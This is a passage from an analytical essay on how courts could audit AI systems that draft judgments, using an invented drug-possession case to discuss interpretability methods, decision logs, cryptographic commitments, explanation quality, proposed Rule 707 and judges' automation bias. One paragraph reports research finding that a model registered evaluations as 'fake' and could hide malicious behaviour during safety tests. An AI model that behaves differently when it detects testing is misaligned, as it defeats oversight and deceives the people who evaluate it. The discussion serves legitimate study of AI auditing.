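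Mahale proposes that anyone who files such a statement should list the defensible analyses in advance, run them all, and report what share support it. A regulator could, for example, require support from at least 80 per cent of them. His evidence comes from one small model and one task. It also concerns which layers produced the verdict, which a court rarely needs to know. Analysts might agree more often on a statement a court could use, such as that the verdict depends on the weight of the drugs, but he did not test that. *Certified Circuits* (2026) pursues a related remedy, a guarantee that a circuit stays the same when researchers replace their examples with equivalent ones.

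### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

When several circuits are available, researchers usually choose the one with the best faithfulness score. To calculate it, they replace the signals from everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output still matches the whole model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether circuits with better scores also match the model's answers more often on new prompts (or, in one task, answer correctly more often). They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that standard search methods had found for four language tasks. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

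Most of these mistakes were small. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the preferred circuit was worse by an average of only one or two percentage points. Replacing the signals with zeros gave worse results. The worse circuit then got the better score in 38 to 44 per cent of pairs, and for one search method the average gap was almost 12 points.

Geng and colleagues trace the problem to the replacement itself, which gives the circuit inputs it would never normally receive. Restoring some of the model's normal signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 pairs that the score had persistently ranked wrongly. They offer the restoration as a diagnosis rather than a better score, because the restored signals may give the circuit information it could not have computed. They also note that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses. An expert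 who presents a circuit to a court should at least show that it predicts the model's answers on new files and that it still ranks first when she changes the replacement signals.

### A shortcut for patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, which is slow in a large model. Many researchers therefore use attribution patching, which estimates a component's effect by multiplying the slope of the output at a single point by the change in the activation. Onami and colleagues scored their law-exam neurons in a similar way. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation, but can be badly wrong if it doesn't.

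Suppose the margin for "guilty" is the square of an activation a, and patching raises a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at a = 1, which is 2, by the change in a, which is also 2, so it estimates the effect as 4, half the true value.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a real example from GPT-2 small. On a name-completion task like Mahale's, one attention head ranks seventh by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, which is 4.4 times too low. The known circuit has about 20 heads, so a researcher who kept the top 20 would have missed this head.

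They find that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and they correct for it by adding a term for the curvature:

corrected effect = slope × change + ½ × curvature × change²

In the example, the curvature is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and the corrected effect is 8, which is exact. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the quick estimate gives a reliability score, here 4/4 = 1. A score near zero means the quick estimate is probably sound. The missed head scored 1.32, far above the suggested warning level of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th place.

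Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with the quick method and correcting only those flagged as doubtful. In one model, a warning level of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The benefit of correction also varied by task. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the typical error for the most important components from 19.8 to 3.5 per cent on the name task, but only from 53.2 to 48.7 per cent on a task about facts. Zhang and Wang tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters.

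A legal expert can avoid much of this uncertainty by directly patching every component she intends to name in court, though she may still have missed others at the screening stage. Onami and colleagues tested their chosen neurons directly, but those tests could not reveal important neurons that the estimate had ranked too low.

### When a feature's name misleads

Researchers usually name a sparse autoencoder's feature after the texts in which it is most active. They may then check the name by steering the model with the feature once, at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active when the model was disclaiming personal thoughts or emotions, and named it "AI self-disclaimer". On questions such as "Are you sentient?", strengthening the feature reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 87.5 to 34.4 per cent, when it should have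 increased it. The model also began to write like a contemplative philosopher.

Most of those answers were also repetitive, so the steering may simply have damaged the model. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a clearer result, because the text remained as varied as usual when the researchers weakened it. Disclaimers fell from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, as one would expect from the feature's name. But the share of answers written as "we" also rose from 5.6 to 100 per cent, which no one could have predicted from the name.

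Features can also have a joint role that isn't apparent from their names. Researchers could weaken any one of three Qwen features, concerned with philosophy, disclaimers and wonder, without spoiling the model's soup recipe. When they weakened all three together, 7 of 72 answers filled up with meaningless codes, compared with 6 of 2,400 after random changes that distorted the activations about as much. A legal feature could have a similar role, so if weakening a "security measures" feature changed a verdict, the reason might be that the model could no longer write coherently about any case.

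Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore recommend testing a feature by steering it at many strengths in both directions, steering it together with related features, and comparing the results with random pushes of matching size. The tester must also measure how varied the text is, because standard software reported no breakdown in some answers that were mostly repetition. Nobody knows how often names mislead in this way. A search through 50 Qwen features confirmed no further cases, but Qwen's text broke down at the strengths the search needed, so the result is weak evidence about how common the problem is.

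### Closed models and who can look inside them

The legal studies used open models with roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters. Courts and law firms mostly rent closed models, which let them send and receive text but not read or alter activations. A finding about Qwen3-8B does not carry over to such a model, just as a parity circuit found in one network does not carry over to another.

Developers can study their own models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on two related models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a set of activations tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. To build it, they measured how small changes in each layer affect the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J for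 each layer, and the lens reads the activations h as

P = softmax(W · norm(J h))

This method adds J to the logit lens to correct for changes in how the model encodes information from layer to layer. In one test, Claude had to copy a sentence about a painting while computing 3² − 2 without writing it out. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", although neither word was in the sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether changing Claude's internal representations would change its answers. When asked to think of a sport, Claude answered "Soccer", but after they swapped the lens direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". Over many such trials, the substituted item was among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time. They then split the model's representation of each concept into the part that lens directions could express and the remainder.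 The first part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder at equal strength.

As with a chain of thought, a suspicious word in the lens would give an auditor something to test, but the absence of one would prove little. When Claude continued a passage set in the past, it used the past tense although the word "past" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared only when Claude was asked when the events took place. A defendant's race could likewise influence a model without a word for it appearing in the lens. The basic lens also covers only single tokens, so it has no entry for a phrase like "rebuttable presumption".

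Building the lens requires the model's parameters, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the work on Claude without the company's cooperation. Outsiders can try the method on open models. The website Neuronpedia hosts readouts for some, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, sets out to reproduce a small example. Anthropic also invited specialists to comment, and its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes comments by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. These comments help readers interpret the results, but a litigant who disputes a supplier's findings would need an expert who can rerun the experiment on the model that the court used.

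### Whether a court needs a causal theory

Suppose researchers prove that one neuron pushed the model towards convicting Brooks, and that it responds to his address. An address can lawfully help to settle which court has jurisdiction or whether the warrant covered the apartment, but it is not evidence of dealing. The neuron's activation could be the same whichever purpose the address served. Similarly, someone has to read the statute to judge whether a component that compares 47 with 28 is legally useful, because it is useful only while the statute's figure is 28 and only if the model then lets Brooks rebut the presumption.

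In *Can AI Really ‘Interpret’ the Law?*, a post on the University of Bristol's law blog, the legal scholar Janeček argues that courts need to know how the AI works. Lawyers have established methods for defending a reading of a text, but none for using generative AI to interpret the law. Users of generative AI get an answer first and an explanation later, if at all. Janeček says that reliable machine-assisted interpretation requires a "robust causal theory of how the model operates in a mechanistic sense", and that good benchmark scores are no substitute.

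Janeček proposes something more modest than a robot judge. A lawyer suggests several readings of a rule such as "no vehicles in the park", and the model estimates how closely each is related to the original wording. He calls this evaluation rather than interpretation. Even this probably wouldn't meet his standard, because the mechanisms he lists, such as word representations and next-token prediction, describe language models in general. They don't explain why a particular model rates one reading above another, and the higher-rated reading might only have more common wording.

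One objection is that validated behaviour should be enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a court can accept a speed camera's reading because someone has checked the camera against known speeds, even if the judge does not understand its electronics. Defenders of the universal inscrutability argument would add that nobody has a causal theory of how judges decide either.

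This objection is strong where testers know the right answers and the test cases resemble the real ones, as with filing deadlines or the 28-gram threshold. It is weaker for questions such as whether explanations like Brooks's are sufficient, because nobody has a list of correct answers. Bench-Capon's networks passed their test with two legal conditions missing. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's activations sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety evaluations, and that suppressing them could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. The manufacturers in the diesel cases were similarly accused of using software that detected the emissions test and reduced emissions while it ran.

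A sound causal theory of a model would help predict its behavior in untested cases, but it would not supply right answers where those are missing. Current methods are also too unreliable to justify requiring such a theory before any software is used. For a routine debt claim, good tests of the model's behavior are better evidence than an uncertain finding about its circuits. When a decision depends on judgment, the lack of a causal theory is one more reason to leave the decision to a person.

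### A ladder of claims

Experts can easily slip from a modest claim about a model to a much stronger one. The table separates four claims, each needing evidence that the previous one does not.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example in the Brooks case |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe finds it in new texts where a word-based classifier fails | The activations distinguish "he uses 4 grams a day" from "his supplier uses 4 grams a day" |
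| The model uses it | Altering it changes verdicts across many files, placebos do not, and other defensible analyses agree | Patching the weight of the drugs changes verdicts, but patching the defendant's age does not |
| It decided this case | Altering it in this file, with the court's own model and settings, changes the verdict more often than rerunning the file does | Convictions for intent fall from 90 in 100 runs to 10 when only the weight changes |
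| It was a lawful ground | A legal argument that the law allows this ground, and evidence that the model applied it correctly | The statute in force sets the threshold at 28 grams, and the model considered his rebuttal |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, explains how to get from the first claim to the second. Features describe activations in isolation, so researchers need circuits to show how a model's components combine them to produce behaviour.

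Redundancy can hide a cause when an auditor tests the third claim, as in ablation. If the 47 grams and the paraphernalia would each have been enough to convict, she has to change them separately and then together.

For legal concepts, the published evidence supports only the weaker claims. Zhang and Ashley's probes partly support the first claim, but vocabulary could explain the probes' scores. Onami and colleagues tested the second claim, but they may only have disrupted the answer format. Liga and colleagues provide better evidence for it, though their work concerns normative judgments in general rather than law. Gurnee and colleagues came close to the third claim when they changed individual answers, but those answers were about topics such as sports.

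Outside tests, such as changing only Brooks's name, can sometimes establish the third claim without the first two. Mechanistic work is more useful for finding possible influences nobody had thought to test, which an auditor can then check by changing the file.

An experiment alone cannot establish the fourth claim. An expert can testify that the weight of the drugs decided the case and that the model treated the presumption as rebuttable. But a judge still has to decide whether Brooks had to persuade the court or only point to some evidence.

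## Assembling the record and assigning responsibility

An appeal court can rely on a test only if the test used the system that handled the case. Suppose an auditor finds that changing the defendant's name changes the verdict in 12 per cent of drug cases. To use this finding in Steven Brooks's appeal, his lawyer has to show which version of the model drafted the judgment convicting him, what instructions it had and what the judge did with the draft. A court can easily log these details at the time, but often nobody can reconstruct them later.

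### What to keep for each decision

| What to log | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model's exact version and settings | Run the same system again |
| The complete prompt, including standing instructions from the court or supplier | Change one instruction and see whether it mattered |
| The case file as the model received it | Find missing pages and scanning errors |
| Every source the software retrieved, with its date | Check that the law was in force |
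| Every output, including drafts that nobody used | See whether someone reran the case to get a different verdict |
| The judge's edits, with times | Separate her reasoning from the model's |
| The sign-off | Identify who answers for the decision |

Suppose the supplier has replaced the model since Brooks's trial. The auditor runs Brooks's file through the new version, which finds simple possession in 95 of 100 runs. The old version might have done the same, which would make the draft conviction a rare accident, or it might have found intent almost every time. The new results fit both possibilities, so a court's contract should require the supplier to keep each version available until the time for appeals has run out.

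A missing prompt causes a similar problem. If the draft held that Brooks had to persuade the court, that reading may have come from the model or from the court's standing instructions. Without the prompt, nobody can tell which to correct.

Unused drafts belong in the log because a model that gives varying verdicts lets its user choose. If it finds intent in 30 per cent of runs, someone who wants that verdict and tries five times will get it at least once with probability

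1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The log would otherwise contain one confident draft and no trace of the others.

### Proving that everyone got the same rule

A log is only as trustworthy as the people who keep it, and a supplier may refuse to publish its rule. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a partial solution in "Accountable Algorithms" (2017), based on a cryptographic commitment. This works like a sealed envelope that anyone can see but nobody can open or alter unnoticed. For a secret scoring rule, it takes three steps:

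1. Before the first case, the authority picks a long random number r and computes c = H(rule, r). H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.
2. The authority publishes c, which reveals nothing useful about the rule.
3. If someone challenges a decision, the authority gives the rule and r to the court. The court computes the string again. If it matches c, the authority has not changed the rule.

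The random number prevents guessing. If a lender committed only to its cut-off of 550 points, a rival could hash every number up to 1,000 and see which hash matched.

An applicant who is not allowed to see the rule can still receive a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets her verify that the committed rule, applied to her data, gives her result, without revealing anything else about the rule. With such proofs, the authority can show that it used the same procedure, fixed in advance, for everyone. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity.

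For a language model, the "rule" consists of the parameters, the standing instructions and the settings, including the starting number for any random draws. Zero-knowledge proofs for billions of parameters take a lot of computation, so a court would more likely appoint an expert to open the commitment in confidence and rerun a sample of cases. The expert would need the same software and similar chips, because small rounding differences can change the verdict in a close case.

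A commitment would have helped in the Austrian credit case, where the company's explanation did not match its actual assessment. It would have done little for the victims of Robodebt, because the Australian government's income-averaging formula was unlawful even if the government could prove that it had applied the same formula to everybody.

### Explanations that a person can act on

People affected by a decision need to know its grounds and what they could do about them, and few want the log itself. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tests whether language models give people those grounds and options when they explain why a rule-based system refused a request.

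In one of the test cases, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which makes it ineligible. The model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets were too high but did not mention the home. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and receive a second refusal because of the home.

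Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without changing what the person asked for. Write each sufficient reason for the refusal as a set of facts, R₁, R₂ and so on, and let C be the facts that the explanation cites and the person may change. The explanation is recourse-valid exactly when C contains at least one fact from every set:

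C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

Here R₁ = {assets} and R₂ = {home}. Citing the assets alone misses R₂.

The study encoded seven rule systems, three for American benefits and four for access to computer systems, and drew 420 refusals from them. Because the rules are exact, a program could compute every reason for each refusal. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations. In the main comparison, which used the standard prompt and refusals with several reasons, 37 per cent of the explanations that stated at least one reason in full were still so incomplete that a person who acted on them would have been refused again.

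When refusals had several reasons, checking whether the stated reasons were true separated useful explanations from useless ones no better than chance (AUC 0.49). Language models acting as reviewers also passed nearly everything when asked whether the reasons were correct. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, reached an AUC of 0.97. Auditors of written reasons should therefore also ask whether acting on the explanation would work.

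The strongest commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations in 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with several reasons, while small open models did so in 23 to 70 per cent. Even strong models did worse when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. Telling a model to name every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate for all the weaker models, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Giving three small models the full list of reasons worked best and brought their average to 95 per cent. Gemma-4-31B fell from 97 to 58 per cent when it had to explain a refusal without seeing the policy. A court should therefore not ask a language model to explain the output of a program that the model cannot inspect.

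Recourse validity is a lenient standard, because the explanation only has to mention the right facts. When 13 models addressed the person directly and the study applied the changes they proposed, the request succeeded in only 8 to 56 per cent of cases. In the three benefit systems, 45 to 86 per cent of refusals with several reasons rested on something the applicant could not change, such as citizenship, so no advice could have worked. Arunkumar V did not measure whether the models say so in these cases.

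The study used invented applicants and simplified benefit rules, and a language model extracted the cited facts from each explanation. One human checked 200 extractions and reached the same verdict on recourse in 95 per cent of them. The rates are therefore weak evidence about real benefit offices, but the logical point does not depend on them.

It also applies to Brooks, who cannot change how much cocaine he had but can attack the grounds of his conviction. A court could find intent because he failed to rebut the presumption, or because the paraphernalia proved intent without it. If the judge accepted both grounds but the judgment mentions only the presumption, his lawyer can defeat the presumption and still lose the appeal because the paraphernalia also supports the finding.

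### When an explanation prevents an appeal

An explanation may also persuade people not to challenge a decision. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a case in which the court had used AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

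On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable ("cognitive trust") averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 after an explanation of the process, and to 4.33 after an explanation of the outcome. Feeling respected was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship.

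People said what they would do in an imaginary case, and a person facing prison may behave differently. But the fact that the ruling was imaginary also makes the result more worrying, because the explanation gained people's trust without describing a real decision.

Whether fewer appeals are good depends on who stops appealing. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly. Without explanations, 40 per cent of the 1,000 appeal. A faithful explanation helps people recognize whether they have grounds, so 60 per cent of those who lost wrongly appeal and 20 per cent of the rest do. A false but reassuring explanation reduces appeals to 25 per cent in both groups.

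| Explanation | Appeals | Wrong decisions that reach a higher court |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 40 |
| Faithful | 240 | 60 |
| False but reassuring | 250 | 25 |

Both kinds of explanation reduce the appeal courts' workload by about the same amount, but false explanations hide more mistakes than giving no reasons does. A useful follow-up to the Dublin experiment would put a legal mistake into half the rulings and measure whether explanations still discourage participants who receive the flawed rulings from appealing.

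The result on respect gives some support to the relational theories of Metikoš and Van Domselaar, since people seemed to care how the court treated them. It also shows how easily software might make people feel they have had a hearing.

### Evidence that a court can test

A court needs evidence that the other side can challenge. In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. An expert on the model that drafted Brooks's judgment should hand over her test files, settings and all her results, including those from tests that found nothing. She should also say whether she claims that the model could have used a fact, that it generally uses that fact, or that the fact decided this case.

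The expert can do none of this without access. If the supplier claims trade secrecy, the court can issue a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers and experts examine confidential material but forbids them to reveal it or use it for anything else. A useful order would also let the expert run altered files through the exact version of the system, as many times as she needs for her statistics, and keep the outputs. If she has to test claims about the model's internals, she also needs to read and change its activations.

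Parties may also offer a program's output as evidence. Suppose the prosecution had a program that rated Brooks's purchase as typical of a dealer, and called the technician who ran it to testify. She could confirm that she ran the program but could not explain how it worked. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, notes that Rule 702 clearly applies if an expert relies on such output, but does not clearly apply if a party presents the output without an expert. The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap.

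The revised draft of May 2026 applies Rule 702's standards to an automated system's output and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, and the draft note suggests convincing validation tests and studies that show a low error rate. Under the note, judges would ask whether the developers validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access.

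If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should in most cases find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and showing that it rarely errs. The committee thus accepts validated behaviour in place of a causal theory, at least for evidence. The note is less convincing when it attributes the difficulty of explaining these systems to machines that have learned to program themselves, because a language model with fixed parameters does not program itself and is just as hard to explain.

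Rule 707 is a proposal that may never become law. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, critics argued that the first version might cover routine evidence such as location data, and that the cost of experts would favour wealthy parties. The committee revised the text but did not advance it, and in June 2026 its parent committee sent it back for more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at a hearing in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The draft's definition, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, could arguably include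 the five-rule program for the Brooks case. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Even if the rule took effect, it would cover only evidence that a party offers at trial. A judge's drafting software doesn't produce such evidence, so Brooks would have to challenge it on appeal. Courts have also barely begun to decide what experts must disclose about their own use of AI. Baker Botts counts only a handful that have considered which of an expert's prompts can enter the record.

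### Totals for a regulator

A regulator needs to see patterns that no single litigant can. A regulator who had received the grounds of every Robodebt appeal the department lost would have seen the same mistake repeatedly.

A court could report, without naming anyone, how many cases each version of the software handled, how often judges changed the draft's conclusion, and the results of repeated tests on a fixed set of files. It should also break these figures down by type of case, since good results on debt claims can hide bad ones on drug charges.

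Appeal rates are a poor measure of quality, because reassuring explanations can lower them without preventing any mistakes. The regulator should therefore have lawyers review a random sample of all decisions, whether or not anyone appealed. If they find serious mistakes in 12 of 300, the rate is 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 6 per cent. Repeating the review after each version change would reveal a large increase in mistakes, but a sample of this size is too small to reliably detect a rise from 4 to 5 per cent.

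### Who answers for what

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists accountability gaps among the ways AI systems fail, such as when nobody can identify who is liable for a harm. Courts can avoid this by deciding in advance that whoever is best placed to prevent each kind of mistake is responsible for it.

| Mistake in the Brooks case | Who should answer | What would prove it |
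|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the statute's threshold, although its instructions for use claim that it applies thresholds | Developer | Tests of that version |
| The model changes without notice | Developer, and the court administration if its contract allowed this | Version records |
| The standing prompt states that Brooks must persuade the court | Court administration, as deployer | The prompt and the name of whoever approved it |
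| Judges have two minutes for each draft | Court administration | Times in the log |
| The judgment cites an invented precedent | Judge, and the developer if it promised verified citations | The retrieved sources |
| The judgment ignores Brooks's explanation | Judge | The file and the judgment |

The third mistake is easy to overlook. Whoever writes that instruction decides a disputed question of law for every judge who uses the tool, although deciding it is a judge's job. A judge should approve any such instruction, and the parties should be able to read it.

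This division matters mainly among the three parties, for example when a court seeks compensation from its supplier. Brooks should not have to work out whose mistake it was. He appeals against the judgment, and the court is responsible for all of it.

### Whether a judge's review is enough

The English position statement makes the judge accountable for every output. Brooks therefore knows whom to hold responsible, but this accountability does not make the judge better at finding mistakes.

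Syed and colleagues place legal systems in their highest tier of risk, because the harm can be irreversible, and human-reviewed drafting in the lowest, because people can easily verify it. A conviction that a system drafts and a human reviews fits both descriptions, but it belongs in the lowest tier only if the review works.

Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that people will catch a computer aid's errors. In "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Those with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010, found such effects in experts as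 well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent them.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia often departed from sentencing recommendations based on a risk score, partly out of leniency towards young defendants. But a reasoned draft is harder to disagree with than a score, because it supplies arguments for its conclusion and leaves out whatever the model overlooked. None of these studies tested judges who sign machine-written judgments.

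The evidence from lawyers' mistakes is only anecdotal. TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı* describes an investigation of published UK judgments, which found that several lawyers, including a Crown prosecutor, had failed to notice invented authorities. Because somebody caught these mistakes, they cannot show how many remain undetected. Lord Sales, a senior judge, thinks the greater long-term danger is that people will gradually lose the ability to recognize mistakes.

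Review can fail even when it catches a good deal. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, k the share of those that the judge corrects, and w the share of correct drafts that she makes worse. The share of wrong judgments is then

e(1 − k) + (1 − e)w

If 10 per cent of the software's drafts are wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those but introduces errors into 2 per cent of the good ones, then 5 + 1.8 = 6.8 per cent of her final judgments are wrong. If she would have erred in only 6 per cent of cases working alone, the software has made her judgments worse, even though she caught half its mistakes.

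A court can estimate k, the share of mistakes that judges catch, in a trial with closed cases. Suppose it plants mistakes in 60 of 300 drafts and judges catch 42 of the 60. The estimate is then 70 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 58 to 82). The court should report the results separately for each kind of mistake, because a judge may spot a false citation but miss an omitted fact.

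It probably also helps if a judge notes her view of each disputed question before opening the draft. She can then compare the two, and the log will show where she changed her mind. In courts that keep deliberations confidential, she could seal the note and log only a cryptographic commitment to it, so that an appeal court could later open the note and verify that she had not rewritten it.

### A record for the 47 grams

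In this invented record, the judge convicted Brooks of possession with intent to distribute, and the appeal court has unsealed her note. "Known" means the log or file establishes the entry. Each test used 100 runs of the version that drafted the judgment. A "short file" is one in which the prosecution relies only on the presumption.

| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | It drafted the judgment, and the judge edited and signed it | Known |
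| System | Exact version and settings logged; supplier is keeping a copy | Known |
| Prompt | Complete; nothing about the burden of proof | Known |
| Law | The statute in force on the day of the search | Known |
| Agreed facts | Brooks possessed 47 grams | Known |
| Burden of proof | The judge noted before opening the draft that Brooks had to persuade the court | Known, but open to appeal |
| Threshold | Short file: expected verdict in every run at 27, 28, 29 and 47 grams, and at 47 with the threshold raised to 60. Other verdicts could still occur in up to about 3 per cent of runs | Tested |
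| Stability | Full file: intent in 63 runs, simple possession in 37 | Tested |
| Brooks's explanation | Without it, intent in 88 runs instead of 63, so it does affect the verdict | Tested |
| Name | With another name, intent in 61 runs instead of 63; too few runs to exclude a difference of 10 points | Tested, inconclusive |
| Other influences | Anything that the draft omits and nobody varied | Unknown |
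| Internal mechanism | The supplier gives no access to activations | Unknown |
| Judge's assessment of the evidence | Undecided in her note; she then adopted the draft's paragraph with two changes of wording | Known |
| Whether the draft persuaded her | The log shows the order of events but not her reasons | Unknown |
| Responsibility | Judge for the decision, court administration for the prompt, supplier for the documented performance of this version | Known |

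Brooks's lawyer would probably begin with the burden of proof, a question of law that the appeal court can decide without an expert. The lawyer could then point out that the judge made up her mind about Brooks's evidence only after reading a draft that reached the opposite conclusion in 37 of 100 runs. That is a good reason to ask the appeal court to weigh the evidence again, though it does not prove the conviction wrong.
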